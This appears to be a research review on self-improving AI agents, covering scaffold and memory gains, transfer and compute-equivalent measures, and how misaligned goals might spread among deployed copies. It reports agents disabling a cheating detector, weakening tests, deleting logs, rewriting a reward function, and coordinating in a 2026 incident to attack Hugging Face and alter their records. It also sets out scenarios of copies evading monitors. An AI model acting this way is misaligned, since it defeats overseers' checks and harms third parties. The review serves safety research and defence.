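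The model itself was no more likely to comply with harmful requests than before. An evaluator who tested it alone would have recorded a refusal rate of 36.3%, and the workflow that lowered this rate came from a search that included no harmful requests. Adding an instruction to consider safety to the step that chooses among the three answers reduced the attack success rate only to 77.5%. A better fix might be to return a refusal whenever at least one of the three answers is a refusal, although this would also block more harmless requests.

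### Rewriting the checks

If an agent can edit the code that measures its success, it can raise its score without getting better at anything. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced an early example. Its agents sometimes claimed to have run tests they had not run, and its developers set it the task of reducing these false claims. The developers counted the claims with a detector that relied on markers in the agent's logs. One version scored well by removing the markers, so the detector could no longer find false claims.

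This goes further than the reward hacking in earlier sections, where a model wrote code to satisfy a faulty test. Here the agent disabled the means of detecting its fault, and the loop would have passed that change on to later versions. Shah and Kathrotia cite audits in which self-improving agents weakened tests, hid error codes or edited scoring scripts that they had permission to change, and another audit in which agents deleted their own logs.

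Outsiders could exploit the same weakness. According to research that Shah and Kathrotia summarise, an attacker who tampers with a few of the tasks an agent learns from can lead it to write permanent rules that turn off security checks, such as the one that verifies a website's identity. The rules still apply in later tasks that nobody has tampered with.

The usual defence is to put the checks where the agent can't change them. Lin and colleagues made the scoring program, the logs and the model's settings read-only, so the agent could not switch to a stronger model or give itself more reasoning time. Xu kept the reference answers and grading tests out of the environment until the agent had finished, then had a script and other agents search the logs for cheating. They confirmed no cases. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the agents would behave without such strict precautions.

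Locking the scoring program prevents tampering with the score, but the scaffold can still lose safeguards that the score doesn't measure. Suppose a scaffold asks the user to confirm before it deletes anything. On a benchmark with a time limit and no user, this step only wastes time, so a loop that keeps whatever scores highest would tend to remove it. Xu recognises that an agent might remove safety restrictions from its own scaffold, and recommends keeping those restrictions outside the scaffold and reviewing the evolved code before use. How often this happens is unclear, because the main results for Agentic Harness Engineering, ELITE and Xu's scaffold measure task success and cost. Running a benchmark of harmful requests on the first and last versions of each scaffold would be a cheap way to find out.

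## Whether run-time gains are gains in general capability

When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote its own scaffold, its scores rose mainly because fewer runs crashed. The agent became more useful, but few people would say the model had become more intelligent. The distinction matters for safety because an agent that has become better at planning could use that ability for almost anything, while memorising one shop's refund rules does not make an agent more dangerous elsewhere.

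### What a higher score can mean

A run-time change can bring out latent ability, which the weights already supported but the original setup left unused, for example by reminding a model to test its code before submitting it. It can also add task knowledge, meaning facts and procedures for one kind of work, such as which of a company's databases holds customer addresses. A system gains general ability if it also gets better at tasks unlike the ones it practised on.

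To find out which of these has happened, evaluators need held-out tasks and a well-prompted copy of the original model. They should expect roughly these results:

| Type of gain | Original model with an engineer's best prompt | Improved system on new tasks of the same kind | Improved system on different kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent ability | Catches up | Better | Sometimes better |
| Task knowledge | Falls short | Better | No better |
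| General ability | Falls short | Better | Better |

The engineer should write the prompt without seeing the practice tasks, because otherwise the prompt may contain the same task knowledge. The comparison is needed because a gain can transfer to different tasks without being a gain in general ability. For example, testing code helps with many kinds of programming, but the original model may need only a reminder to do it.

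*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Hongqiang Lin, Chao Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test in simulated financial markets. An agent with fixed weights trades through five episodes and can update its memory or skills after each one. The researchers then freeze the memory and skills and test the agent on new episodes of the same kind, as well as on shifted episodes, where the market data looks different or the agent faces different opponents. Finally, they switch off the stored memory and skills. If performance doesn't fall, these weren't responsible for the gain.

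Seven of the nine methods compared with a non-learning baseline improved trading on similar episodes, but only three of those seven also improved it on shifted ones. The best method's gain in benchmark score fell from 1.60 on similar episodes to 0.54 on shifted ones. Another method, SkillOpt, gained 0.76 on similar episodes, yet switching off its skill made almost no difference across the held-out episodes. Trading results are noisy, so the small differences between methods mean little. Still, testing only on similar episodes would have overstated how much most of these agents had learned.

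### Converting gains into training compute

Five extra points on a maths test and five on a medical test may represent very different amounts of progress. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement.

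The compute-equivalent gain from an improvement is C′/C, where C is the compute used to train the model that receives the improvement, and C′ is the estimated training compute that a model without the improvement would need to match the improved model's score.

Suppose a model scores 50% on a maths test, and each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 percentage points. A new prompt raises the score to 57%. Getting those 7 points from training would take about 5 times as much compute (10^(7/10)), so the prompt's compute-equivalent gain is about 5. If the same prompt adds nothing on a translation test, its gain there is 1 (10^0). Five times the training compute would probably have improved both scores.

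Davidson and colleagues likewise point out that a technique can match five times the compute on one benchmark without being as useful overall. Measuring gains in equivalent compute puts improvements on a common scale, but it doesn't distinguish between gains in latent ability, task knowledge and general ability.

They ran no experiments of their own and relied on published results, which often gave only a lower bound. For example, Toolformer was a model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers had fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On some benchmarks it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain there was more than 20. Most of the techniques in the survey were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold one. These are some of the estimates:

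| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of original training compute | Running cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Prompt to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| LATS, an agent scaffold | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 |
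| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| InstructGPT | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | About 0.31% | 1 |

Gains can be uneven, as the InstructGPT row shows. The developers trained the model on examples of people following instructions and on human preferences. It became much better at following instructions, but many of its other scores stayed the same.

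The table also shows that the survey's headline result covers both run-time improvement and fine-tuning. Among the techniques with an estimate, only the first three in the table used no fine-tuning. The others changed some weights, either in the main model or in a second model that checked its answers. The three without fine-tuning still produced large gains, but they made the model 5 to 80 times as expensive to run.

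All these figures come from models of 2023 or earlier and probably don't carry over to current ones. Developers now train models to reason step by step, so telling a model to do so should add much less than it did then. The multiplier can also depend on the amount of compute at which researchers measure it, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports for improvements in training methods. In the maths example, if the prompt adds only 3 points to a model with a hundred times the training compute, its compute-equivalent gain at that scale is 10^0.3, or about 2.

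Later estimates are scarce and don't measure quite the same thing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions a "purported" threefold yearly increase in effective training compute from improvements made after the main training run. This figure also doesn't isolate gains made with fixed weights. The essay also cites an estimate that several techniques can each cut the training compute needed by about tenfold, in exchange for a somewhat more than tenfold increase in inference compute.

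*TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems plan and interpret experiments, provides a more recent comparison using one model, Claude Opus 5. A more elaborate scaffold made the model 1.38 times as compute-efficient as its maximum reasoning setting alone, which *TasteVal* equates to 1.4 months of progress. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the scaffold may not have helped at all. It also raised the total cost by 53%. The multiplier describes how efficiently the model does research, so it isn't comparable with the figures from 2023.

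### How far skills carry over

The most direct evidence about general ability comes from systems that learn on one set of tasks and are tested on another. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) compared five methods that rewrite a skill after each round of practice with a sixth that writes a skill only once. Each method produced a skill for each of six benchmarks, including spreadsheet editing, software repair and medical conversations. All the methods used the same model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, and the researchers withheld the test tasks until each method had chosen its final skill.

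For each skill, the researchers calculated the gain in percentage points over the same agent without a skill, on both the training tasks and the test tasks. Subtracting the training gain from the test gain shows how well the improvement carried over. If a skill gains 10 points in training and 6 in testing, the difference is −4, so part of the gain was specific to the training tasks.

Of the 36 final skills, 21 improved performance on the training tasks. Five of those kept the whole gain on the test tasks, 13 kept part of it, and 3 kept none. Ten of the 36 left the agent worse on the test tasks than it was with no skill.

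Some shrinkage is unavoidable, because choosing a version by its score sometimes favours a lucky one. But Piao and colleagues also read the skills and found that many presented the solution to one task as a rule for every task. In one run, the skill's original instruction was to create a summary file when the task required one. A later edit changed this to always creating one, which raised the training score by 5 points and lowered the test score by 5. An earlier edit in the same run, which added general checks on files and tables, raised the training score by only 2.5 points but the test score by 10.

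A developer therefore can't rely on the training score to decide which edits to keep. Reading the skill helps somewhat. When Piao and colleagues had a language model rate finished skills, its ranking agreed with the test results in 86% of pairs. The model was much worse at predicting the effect of a single edit, and it rated both edits above as harmful.

Their own method, GSO, keeps only a short guide to writing skills. For each new task, the model uses the guide to write a skill, which the system discards after the task. GSO scored 4.3 to 22.5 points above the best existing method on every benchmark, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because only GSO could check its answer and try again once. A guide that mentions no particular file or column sounds closer to general ability, but the researchers trained a separate version for each benchmark and didn't test whether one would help with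 another.

That limit applies to all of Piao and colleagues' results. Their test tasks were new spreadsheets, new software projects or new medical specialties, so a skill could pass these tests by supplying knowledge of one type of task.

### Memories that help new tasks and new models

*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains in a simulated customer service job, where an agent handles returns and exchanges for a shop. The paper's system, Recuris, read the agent's failures on 16 tasks and wrote a memory of skills and checks to prevent them. The researchers then tested several versions of this memory on 86 tasks the system had not seen. The agent's success rate started at 54%, and every version it actually used raised the rate by 9 to 17 percentage points.

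One version of the memory accidentally served as a control, because a faulty connection kept the agent from loading it on any of the 86 tasks. Its gain was 3.8 points, which could easily be chance. So the other versions' gains depended on what was in the memory.

In the logs, the agent without Recuris sometimes told a customer that everything was confirmed but never recorded the return or exchange in the shop's database. With the memory, it made more of the necessary database changes. The model must already have been able to make them, so part of the gain seems to come from the memory making it use that ability more reliably. The rest may come from knowledge of the shop's procedures.

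Yu and colleagues also built memories from an airline's customer service tasks, and found no clear gain on unseen tasks from that airline. The agent already succeeded on 73% and 81% of the tasks in the two test sets, and few of its failures were of a kind the memories could fix. A general improvement in reasoning should have helped with at least some of the other failures.

Memory can also carry over between models. Yu and colleagues took a memory developed with one mid-sized model and gave it, unchanged, to three other models. On the shop tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 58.3% to 76.1% and Claude Opus 5's from 72.4% to 87.9%. Gemini 3.7 Flash gained 4.8 points, which may have been due to chance. The full set of shop tasks included those that had shaped the memory, so the comparison probably overstates the gain on new work, but it shows that the stored advice wasn't specific to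 one model's weights.

None of this tests whether memory from one kind of work helps with another. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) went further by giving coding agents memories drawn only from other benchmarks. An agent fixing software bugs, for instance, might receive lessons from programming competitions or machine learning research. The researchers used six benchmarks and counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

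GPT-5-mini's average score rose from 52.3% to 56.0%, which works out to about 18 more tasks solved out of roughly 490. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 2.6 points and Qwen3-Coder-480B gained 1.8. These gains are small, but all three models improved. On a benchmark of reproducing scientific results, GPT-5-mini gained 7.8 points, but DeepSeek gained only 1.1 and Qwen did not improve, so GPT-5-mini's larger gain may have been luck.

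The gain depended on the form of the memory. Short general lessons raised GPT-5-mini's score by the full 3.7 points, while raw records of past commands raised it by only 1.1 and lowered its score on Terminal-Bench 2. According to Kim and colleagues, the benefit came mostly from working habits, such as inspecting a program's structure first and testing changes carefully, rather than from reusable code. If a short hand-written prompt with the same advice worked equally well, most of this gain would reflect latent ability.

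### Changing the prompt or changing the weights

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, the comparison of eight ways of adapting a model, has a measure designed for this question. Let R(i, k) be the system's accuracy on task k after it has practised on the first i tasks. Forward transfer is the average over later tasks of

R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k).

The measure compares the system's accuracy on each task just before it practises on that task with the untouched model's accuracy on the same task. If the first is higher on average, earlier practice prepared the system for tasks it hadn't yet reached.

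In one test, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* had Qwen3-8B read companies' annual reports and predict whether the share price would rise over the next 30 days. The model practised on one year at a time, from 2015 to 2020. Accuracy started near 50%, no better than guessing. Both methods that changed only the prompt got worse at predicting later years. One of them had written standard advice on financial analysis into the prompt, which didn't help with filings from years it hadn't seen. A fine-tuning method that keeps each new version of the model close to the previous one reached about 62% on later years. (Fewer later years remain as practice advances, so the last and best figures rest on the least data.)

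Changing the weights doesn't always work better. Ordinary fine-tuning stayed near chance, and a reinforcement learning method did worse on later years because the rewards were so noisy. On a test of facts that had changed in Wikipedia, the model learned the new facts best with one of the prompt methods. That method also made its answers about unchanged facts worse, but by less than the fine-tuning method that had done best on the financial task.

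Keeping several prompts instead of overwriting one can prevent much of the forgetting that GEPA, the prompt-rewriting method in that comparison, showed when the tasks changed from financial questions to biology. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) repeated the same sequence of tasks with a method that keeps a collection of prompts and chooses one for each request. After the biology stage, GEPA had gained 4.6 points on biology and lost 11.8 on earlier tasks, reinforcement learning had gained 20.6 and lost 8.3, and the collection of prompts had gained 19.5 and lost 0.3.

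A system with fixed weights can learn several subjects about as well as one whose weights are updated, and forget less. In these tests, a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Luna, revised the prompts and chose among them, so some of the gain may reflect Luna's knowledge. A system with a separate prompt for each subject has also accumulated knowledge of those subjects, which is valuable but won't necessarily help with a new one.

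### Whether fixed weights set a ceiling

None of these experiments asked a model to master ideas that were absent from its training. Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) that mastering such ideas requires changing the weights. He distinguishes building new ways of understanding the world from keeping track of information, which a longer context or better notes can help with.

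His main argument is a thought experiment. Suppose developers train a model on text with everything about linear algebra removed, then put a linear algebra textbook in its context. Could the model answer hard questions that go beyond the book?

Byrnes predicts that a language model couldn't learn an unfamiliar subject from a textbook without weight updates, because it produces each token in a forward pass, a single trip through a fixed number of layers. The ideas in the textbook build on each other, so nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication. A model that had never encountered any of these ideas would have to work through the whole chain within one pass. Writing notes wouldn't help, because the model would have to make sense of them in the next pass with the same weights and the same number of layers. A human student can understand her notes the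 following week because her brain has changed in the meantime.

One commenter replied that notes can carry results from the last layers of one pass into the first layers of the next. The commenter argued that if the model explains a matrix well enough, later passes can quickly understand the idea and build on it, and that reinforcement learning could train models to write explanations that suit them. Byrnes answered that the textbook already contains good explanations, and that notes only add more material of the same kind.

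The two sides disagree about whether any text could make a deep new idea usable within a single forward pass. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run the experiment. It would be a good test, especially if researchers also fine-tuned a copy of the model on the same textbook. If the copy could answer the hard questions and the original couldn't, no matter how long it worked, that would strongly support Byrnes's view.

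He also cites mathematicians who say that language models haven't produced useful new concepts. He wrote this in March 2026, and AI systems have since resolved a number of open conjectures. Those results are a reason to be careful about claiming that fixed weights can't do something, but they don't settle whether the models can produce useful new concepts, since a proof may need only a new combination of existing ideas.

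The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. After each task, a model would write short memories that stay in its context and longer documentation that it can look up. In an example with invented numbers, a model with a context of a million tokens reserves half for the current task. If it completes ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each, it can work for 50 days before the other half is full. By then the developer may have released a better model, which inherits and compresses the memories.

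The essay concedes that gains in intelligence would come only with the next model. So the two authors largely agree about what notes can do, but disagree about how much useful work requires more. Accurate notes are probably enough for an agent answering a company's phones, but Byrnes thinks they would be hopeless for a century of original science. AI research is a harder case, because the commenter who defended notes suggested that a model could automate it without inventing anything as deep as linear algebra. The field's main concepts are already in the training data, the commenter argued, and many easy improvements remain. If so, even a limit on forming new concepts would provide little reassurance about self-improving AI.

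### Whether a new scaffold widens what a model can reach

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, take an intermediate position. They accept that fixed weights limit what an agent can do, but argue that the agent may be far below that limit and that rewriting the scaffold can let it achieve results it couldn't before.

Their formal argument is short. Suppose a score V between 0 and 1 measures the quality of an agent's work, which starts at V₀, and round t of revision adds η_t. The gains can't add up to more than the remaining room, so

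η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀,

and they must eventually shrink towards zero. The same holds for any lower ceiling, such as the best result the agent can reach with its current tools.

V\*(W) is the best result that weights W could achieve with any scaffold the model can build. Rewriting the scaffold can't raise V\*(W), but it might raise the lower limit set by the current tools. For example, an agent might write a script that runs each test in isolation, which lets it check changes it couldn't check before. Its gains could then speed up again after seeming to level off, so its behaviour won't necessarily stay steady just because nobody has retrained the model.

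This is a hypothesis, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues say they haven't tested it. They propose holding the model fixed, adding features to the scaffold one at a time, and measuring both the gain from each round of revision and how many tasks the agent can solve when given many attempts. If a new feature let the agent solve tasks it had failed in every earlier attempt, the feature would have expanded the set of tasks the model can solve. The test needs repeated attempts because a single-attempt score would also rise if a feature only made success more likely on tasks the agent could already solve.

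The evidence is only descriptive. On 55 real software faults, improvement nearly stopped after the first round of revision. In 401 development sessions, the amount of code changed between saved versions fell steadily. But the same pattern appeared in 9,395 sessions from before AI coding tools, so the levelling off may have nothing to do with fixed weights.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody can measure V\*(W), and it could be very high. A model with a terminal can write any program it can think of, and that program may do things the model can't do by itself, or even train another model. Byrnes allows that a language model could in principle carry out any computation step by step through its context, but dismisses this as unrealistic and irrelevant because the model wouldn't understand what it was computing. That may be a fair reply in a debate about understanding, but a program can do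 damage even if the model that wrote it doesn't understand how it works.

### From run-time gains to the next model's weights

The ceiling on run-time gains applies to one set of weights, and a developer can raise it by training a new model on what the old one achieved with run-time help. The developer lets the old model work on hard problems with extra computation, tools and memory, keeps the results that pass a check, and trains the new model to produce them directly. The new model can then solve, with little help, problems that the old one could solve only with a lot of help.

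Versions of this process are several years old. In one technique from Davidson and colleagues' survey, a model wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a program checked the solutions, and researchers fine-tuned the model on the correct ones. The fine-tuning used about 0.04% as much compute as the original training. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Qwen3-8B failed every chain of three or more dependent steps in an email application. After the researchers fine-tuned it on a stronger agent's successful attempts, it completed 40% of the three-step chains and 6.7% of the ten-step ones.

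Copying a stronger agent helps a weak model catch up, but it can't improve the best model. The best model has to learn from the better examples it produces itself with run-time help.

Developers can also train a model to make better use of its state. *Prosaic Continual Learning* sketches a method in which a model writes notes after finishing a task, and fresh copies use them on the same task, similar tasks and unrelated ones. The model is rewarded for how well the copies do, with a penalty for long notes. The essay's author hasn't tested this, but it would discourage the overgeneral lessons that Piao and colleagues found, because a lesson that harmed unrelated tasks would lower the reward. Some run-time results may also reach later models without developers planning it. One reader of the essay pointed out that documentation published on the web can end up in the next model's training data.

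Whether this process compounds depends on what happens to the benefit of run-time help as models improve. Let a_n be a model's unaided ability after n cycles, on a scale with no upper limit, and let g_n be the amount that run-time help adds. If training preserves a share ρ of that gain, then

a_{n+1} = a_n + ρ g_n.

Suppose run-time help adds 10 points at first, and training carries 80% of the gain over to the next model. If the benefit of run-time help halves with every new model, successive models gain 8, 4, 2 and so on, and the total gain never exceeds 16. If the benefit stays at 10, each model gains another 8. Progress accelerates only if better models get more out of run-time help than earlier models.

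The evidence is mixed on whether run-time gains are gains in general capability. In AISI's cyber tests, newer models gained more from larger token budgets than older ones did, but workflow memory helped newer models less than it had helped GPT-4. A model that already has the benefit of one kind of help may need a different kind to improve further.

The check on the results matters at least as much. Reliable checks are most common in mathematics and programming, so the process is most likely to continue for many cycles there. With a weaker check, the developer trains the next model on mistakes that looked like successes, and that model's attempts become the training examples for the cycle after that. McKee-Reid and colleagues' fine-tuned model sometimes rewrote its own reward function, which shows that bad behavior can pass into the weights this way, and deleting the old system's notes would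 not remove it.

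## How goals can change and spread during deployment

A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, and many of them share files, a codebase or a memory store. What one copy writes there can influence the others without retraining. Most of the failures described so far concern how an agent carries out a user's task. A change in an agent's goals would be more serious, because it could affect every task the agent takes on.

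Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users would reject. Alex Mallen, who works at an AI safety research group, has argued that misalignment could start in a few running copies of a well-behaved model and then spread. He made the argument in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* and later applied it to companies' own safety assessments in *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, both from Redwood Research.

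### How a rare goal could become common

Mallen considers a model that behaves well almost everywhere but occasionally adopts a harmful goal, for example when it receives an unusually ambitious task in the real world. A copy with a long-term goal can achieve little in one session, so it has a reason to make later copies share the goal, whereas a copy whose only goal is to pass today's tests does not. The harmful goals most likely to persist after arising by chance are therefore those that require long-term influence, and Mallen thinks many of these are dangerous.

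In Mallen's example, an AI system sometimes objects to the way its developer treats AI systems. Usually it does something trivial about this, such as replacing meaningless filler text with something more pleasant. Occasionally it writes a prominent note in a shared memory that people can't read, so that later copies will care more about the issue. Over time the concern could become strong enough for copies to seek power over the developer, perhaps by secretly tampering with the training data of future models. He points out that the original motive might even be justified.

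Goals can spread through channels other than a memory store, since copies also read each other's code, workplace messages and posts on the public internet. A more capable copy might set itself up on the company's computers without permission, then alter the instructions or memory files that other copies receive. The spread can also be unintentional. Models tend to continue patterns in their context, so a copy may pick up a habit from an earlier copy's work.

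Epidemiologists have a simple way of describing this kind of process. Suppose the goal arises on its own in a small share ε of sessions, and each affected session passes it on to R later sessions on average. If R is below 1, each spontaneous case leads to

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

affected sessions in total, including the first. With R = 0.5, that is only two. If R is 2, the tenth round of spread alone adds 1,024 affected sessions, and the growth continues until something stops it. In these terms, Mallen's claim is that long-term goals tend to raise their own R.

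### What tests before release would see

Tests of the original model mostly measure ε. Suppose the goal arises in one in 100,000 sessions. Evaluators who run 5,000 realistic scenarios have about a 95% chance of never seeing it. If users then run ten million sessions, the goal will arise about 100 times, and what happens next depends on R.

Running more scenarios helps only if they contain whatever triggers the goal. Mallen suspects some triggers appear only in real use, where an agent can access more computing power and influence more people. Evaluators could also give the model an artificial memory as large as a real one. But copies of the model build up a real memory store over months, repeating some notes and dropping others, and he doubts evaluators could reproduce that history in advance.

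Mallen also thinks this route requires less capability than deceptive alignment, in which a model acquires a bad goal in training and hides it until after release. A deceptive model has to behave well in nearly every test and still act on its goal later. In Mallen's scenario, the model has almost nothing to hide during testing, because the goal hasn't yet appeared or appears too rarely to notice.

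This advantage applies only to the early stage. Once the goal begins to spread, the copies that hold it must avoid the developer's monitoring, which also takes stealth and planning. Mallen accepts that current models are poor at both, so he considers the scenario quite unlikely for now. He still thinks it is the most plausible near-term route to a model that consistently works against its developer. In his earlier essay, he called the risk speculative and wrote that nobody had yet seen a clear example.

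Starting with a mostly well-behaved model also helps developers because they can reset to it, or have a fresh copy without the shared memory watch the others. That copy may miss a problem, though, because it lacks their context. Splitting the memory into separate stores or clearing it regularly should lower R, but would also lose some useful lessons. Asking the affected copies to report suspicious notes is easier but less reliable, since a copy that agrees with a note may choose not to report it.

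### Revising aims through reflection

The first harmful goal could come from an agent's own reasoning. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on agents that keep learning after release, describes how an agent might reconsider its aims while it works and save the result. For instance, a customer service agent is told to be both honest and helpful, but finds that a truthful answer would cost a customer a refund. It decides that helpfulness matters more and writes this ranking in its notes. The agent will read the ranking in later sessions, as will any copies that share its notes.

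There are several reasons to expect agents to reflect like this. Planning already involves asking whether a subgoal is worth pursuing, and an agent that can question a subgoal may also question a larger goal. An agent may also reflect on its goals when its instructions conflict or human preferences are unclear. Some developers encourage reflection too. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the values the company wants the model to have, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine its core values and come to endorse them.

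A change of belief can also change what an agent values. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity. He argued from this that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future welfare while being indifferent to other people's. An AI system that valued conscious welfare might similarly come to believe that consciousness, as people usually understand it, doesn't exist. It could then keep the value anyway, transfer it to something else, or give it up.

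The essay's main concern is value systematization, the researcher Richard Ngo's term for an agent coming to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. His example is a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, caring chiefly about maximising welfare. This kind of reasoning has led people to extend moral concern to animals, but an extreme version that counts only suffering could lead someone to favour killing everyone to end it.

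The essay notes that several other researchers disagree with its view of reflection. An agent can think hard about how to achieve a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile, and developers may train it not to question its instructions. They can also use character training, which aims to give a model stable values and personality. If those values are deep enough, reflection might refine them without overturning them. The essay expresses cautious optimism that the methods will improve.

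Fixed weights should help character training last, because every session starts from the same trained character. An argument for a new aim, saved in a note, has to persuade the model again in each session. But the same model wrote the note, so an argument that persuaded it once will probably persuade it again. Text in the context can also weaken trained behaviour, as happened with the coding agent that stopped refusing harmful requests.

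The essay offers arguments but no experiments, so it provides no direct evidence about goals. Researchers could let an agent resolve a conflict between its values, then give some fresh copies its conclusion and others the opposite conclusion. If the copies followed both conclusions equally, they would just be obeying whatever they read. If they followed the original agent's conclusion and rejected the opposite one, that would suggest that reflection can produce a lasting aim that the model's character supports.

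Reflection could also make the spread of goals more dangerous. An agent might pick up a vague bad habit in one kind of task, reason its way from that habit to a coherent long-term goal, and then save the goal where other copies of the agent will read it. If the agent saves its notes in plain language, a monitor would at least have a chance to notice the change.

### Grok and the copied personas

In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, often called itself "MechaHitler" for a time. Mallen cites this as a case in which a trait that began as a fluke spread during deployment through text that copies of the model wrote and read on the public internet.

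The episode shows that a rare and offensive trait can become common while a model is in use, but not that Grok had a long-term goal or tried to recruit other copies. Mallen's brief account also doesn't separate the effect of reading earlier posts from other possible causes, such as a change in the chatbot's instructions. To separate them, researchers would have to give the same version of Grok the same questions with and without those posts in its context.

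Users have carried other personas from chat to chat. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* draws on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, in which Adele Lopez describes "spiral personas" that chatbots adopt in some conversations. These personas encourage users to bring them back in new chats, share short prompts that recreate them, and post descriptions of them online.

Here the text does contain a request to spread, but people do the copying, and they don't pass on personas they dislike. Chain letters also spread because they contain a request to copy them, and nobody concludes that the letters have goals. The personas are good evidence that text alone can recreate a character in a new session, and that characters become more common when their text includes a request for copies. Because these personas relied on willing users, they are weak evidence that a model would plan its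 own spread without one.

An agent with access to a computer might not need that user. The same essay describes a threat scenario by the writer Egg Syntax, *Personality Self-Replication*, in which an agent copies the files that define its personality and starts new agents with them. These files are much easier to copy than a model's weights. Storing memories as text therefore makes them easier for an agent to spread, although it also makes them easier for people to inspect. Outsiders can also plant harmful records in an agent's memory, and may add them one at a time so that no single record looks suspicious.

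### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several of its models, to attempt a cybersecurity benchmark. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which tests advanced AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research.

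Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. They divided up the work, and one agent became a leading organiser, sending about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received an assignment that traced back to it. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it lay outside their tasks. They also researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and some succeeded on a small scale.

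More than 50 agents had joined this coordination within a few hours of the first message, and about 700 were taking part in the attack within three days. This happened during an evaluation, so the plan spread without the agents being retrained.

The incident is much weaker evidence that *goals* can spread, because an agent can adopt a better method of cheating without changing its goals. The agents with impossible tasks already had the same aim, which was to pass their own tests, and they needed information and help from each other. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scoring program worked.

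Some agents did run experiments that risked failing their own task in order to gather information for the group. That looks more like a change of goal, from an individual score to a collective one. But some of these agents believed they had already spoiled their own chances of passing, so they may have thought they had little to lose. A better test would be to give the messages to fresh agents with solvable tasks. If those agents also sacrificed their scores for the group, the messages would have changed their priorities.

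METR's evidence is unusually detailed but incomplete. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 transcripts. The data also lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity.

Anthropic also had cybersecurity incidents in 2026, in which its models took harmful actions during exercises. Anthropic reports that each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which never tried to coordinate with other agents. So running capable agents doesn't always lead to this kind of cooperation, though the two companies' agents worked under different conditions.

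### How developers assess the risk

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its April risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes in section 5.5.3 how misalignment could spread between copies of Claude. One copy comes across information that makes it misaligned, then tries to pass its new aims to other copies by editing code, sending internal messages or asking employees to post online. Anthropic thinks this would probably fail, because automated monitors or employees see most of these channels and recent models struggle to encode messages in complex ways that a monitor can't read.

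The company expects that at least one employee would come across the information if it reached hundreds of copies over a few days. It also thinks a first attempt would probably be noticed, either because the misalignment failed to spread far enough or because the resulting behaviour was obvious. The public internet is less monitored, but Mythos Preview was not widely available, and any bad influence from outside would still be subject to the company's internal checks.

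Mallen largely agrees with this assessment for Mythos Preview but doubts that it will hold for more capable models. He expects two arguments that Anthropic might then rely on to be too weak. One is that earlier models never spread misalignment, so a slightly more capable model won't either. Each gain in capability weakens that argument, and Mallen says his colleague Ryan Greenblatt has sometimes seen milder forms of spread in his own work with Claude.

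The other argument is that a copy which adopts a bad goal by chance won't happen to do so when it could spread the goal unnoticed. Mallen replies that such a copy may not try unless it sees a good opportunity, so attempts could be concentrated where they are most likely to succeed. In its own report, Anthropic considers a related coincidence, where the situation that triggers misalignment also offers a good chance to do damage, and calls it rare but possible.

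Mallen also criticises the report for discussing the issue in only one section. The overall alignment assessment allows for misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, but it attributes the remaining risk to new ways of using the model, such as an untried scaffold, and omits the possibility that one copy might influence another. He wants Anthropic to add the spread of misalignment to its list of risk pathways, and to assess whether a model's motivations stay stable throughout its deployment. The closest of the six existing pathways is a persistent rogue internal deployment, meaning copies that keep running inside the company without permission, but misalignment could spread through an ordinary shared file without any such deployment.

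Mallen found no discussion of this kind of spread in the other developers' documents he checked. Google DeepMind's system card for Gemini 3.1 and xAI's card for Grok 4.1 contain no substantive analysis of how people might lose control of the model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives more of the relevant evidence, such as results on monitoring. Meta's report on Muse Spark goes further and includes an overall judgement on loss of control. He checked only these models' documents, so later system cards may differ.

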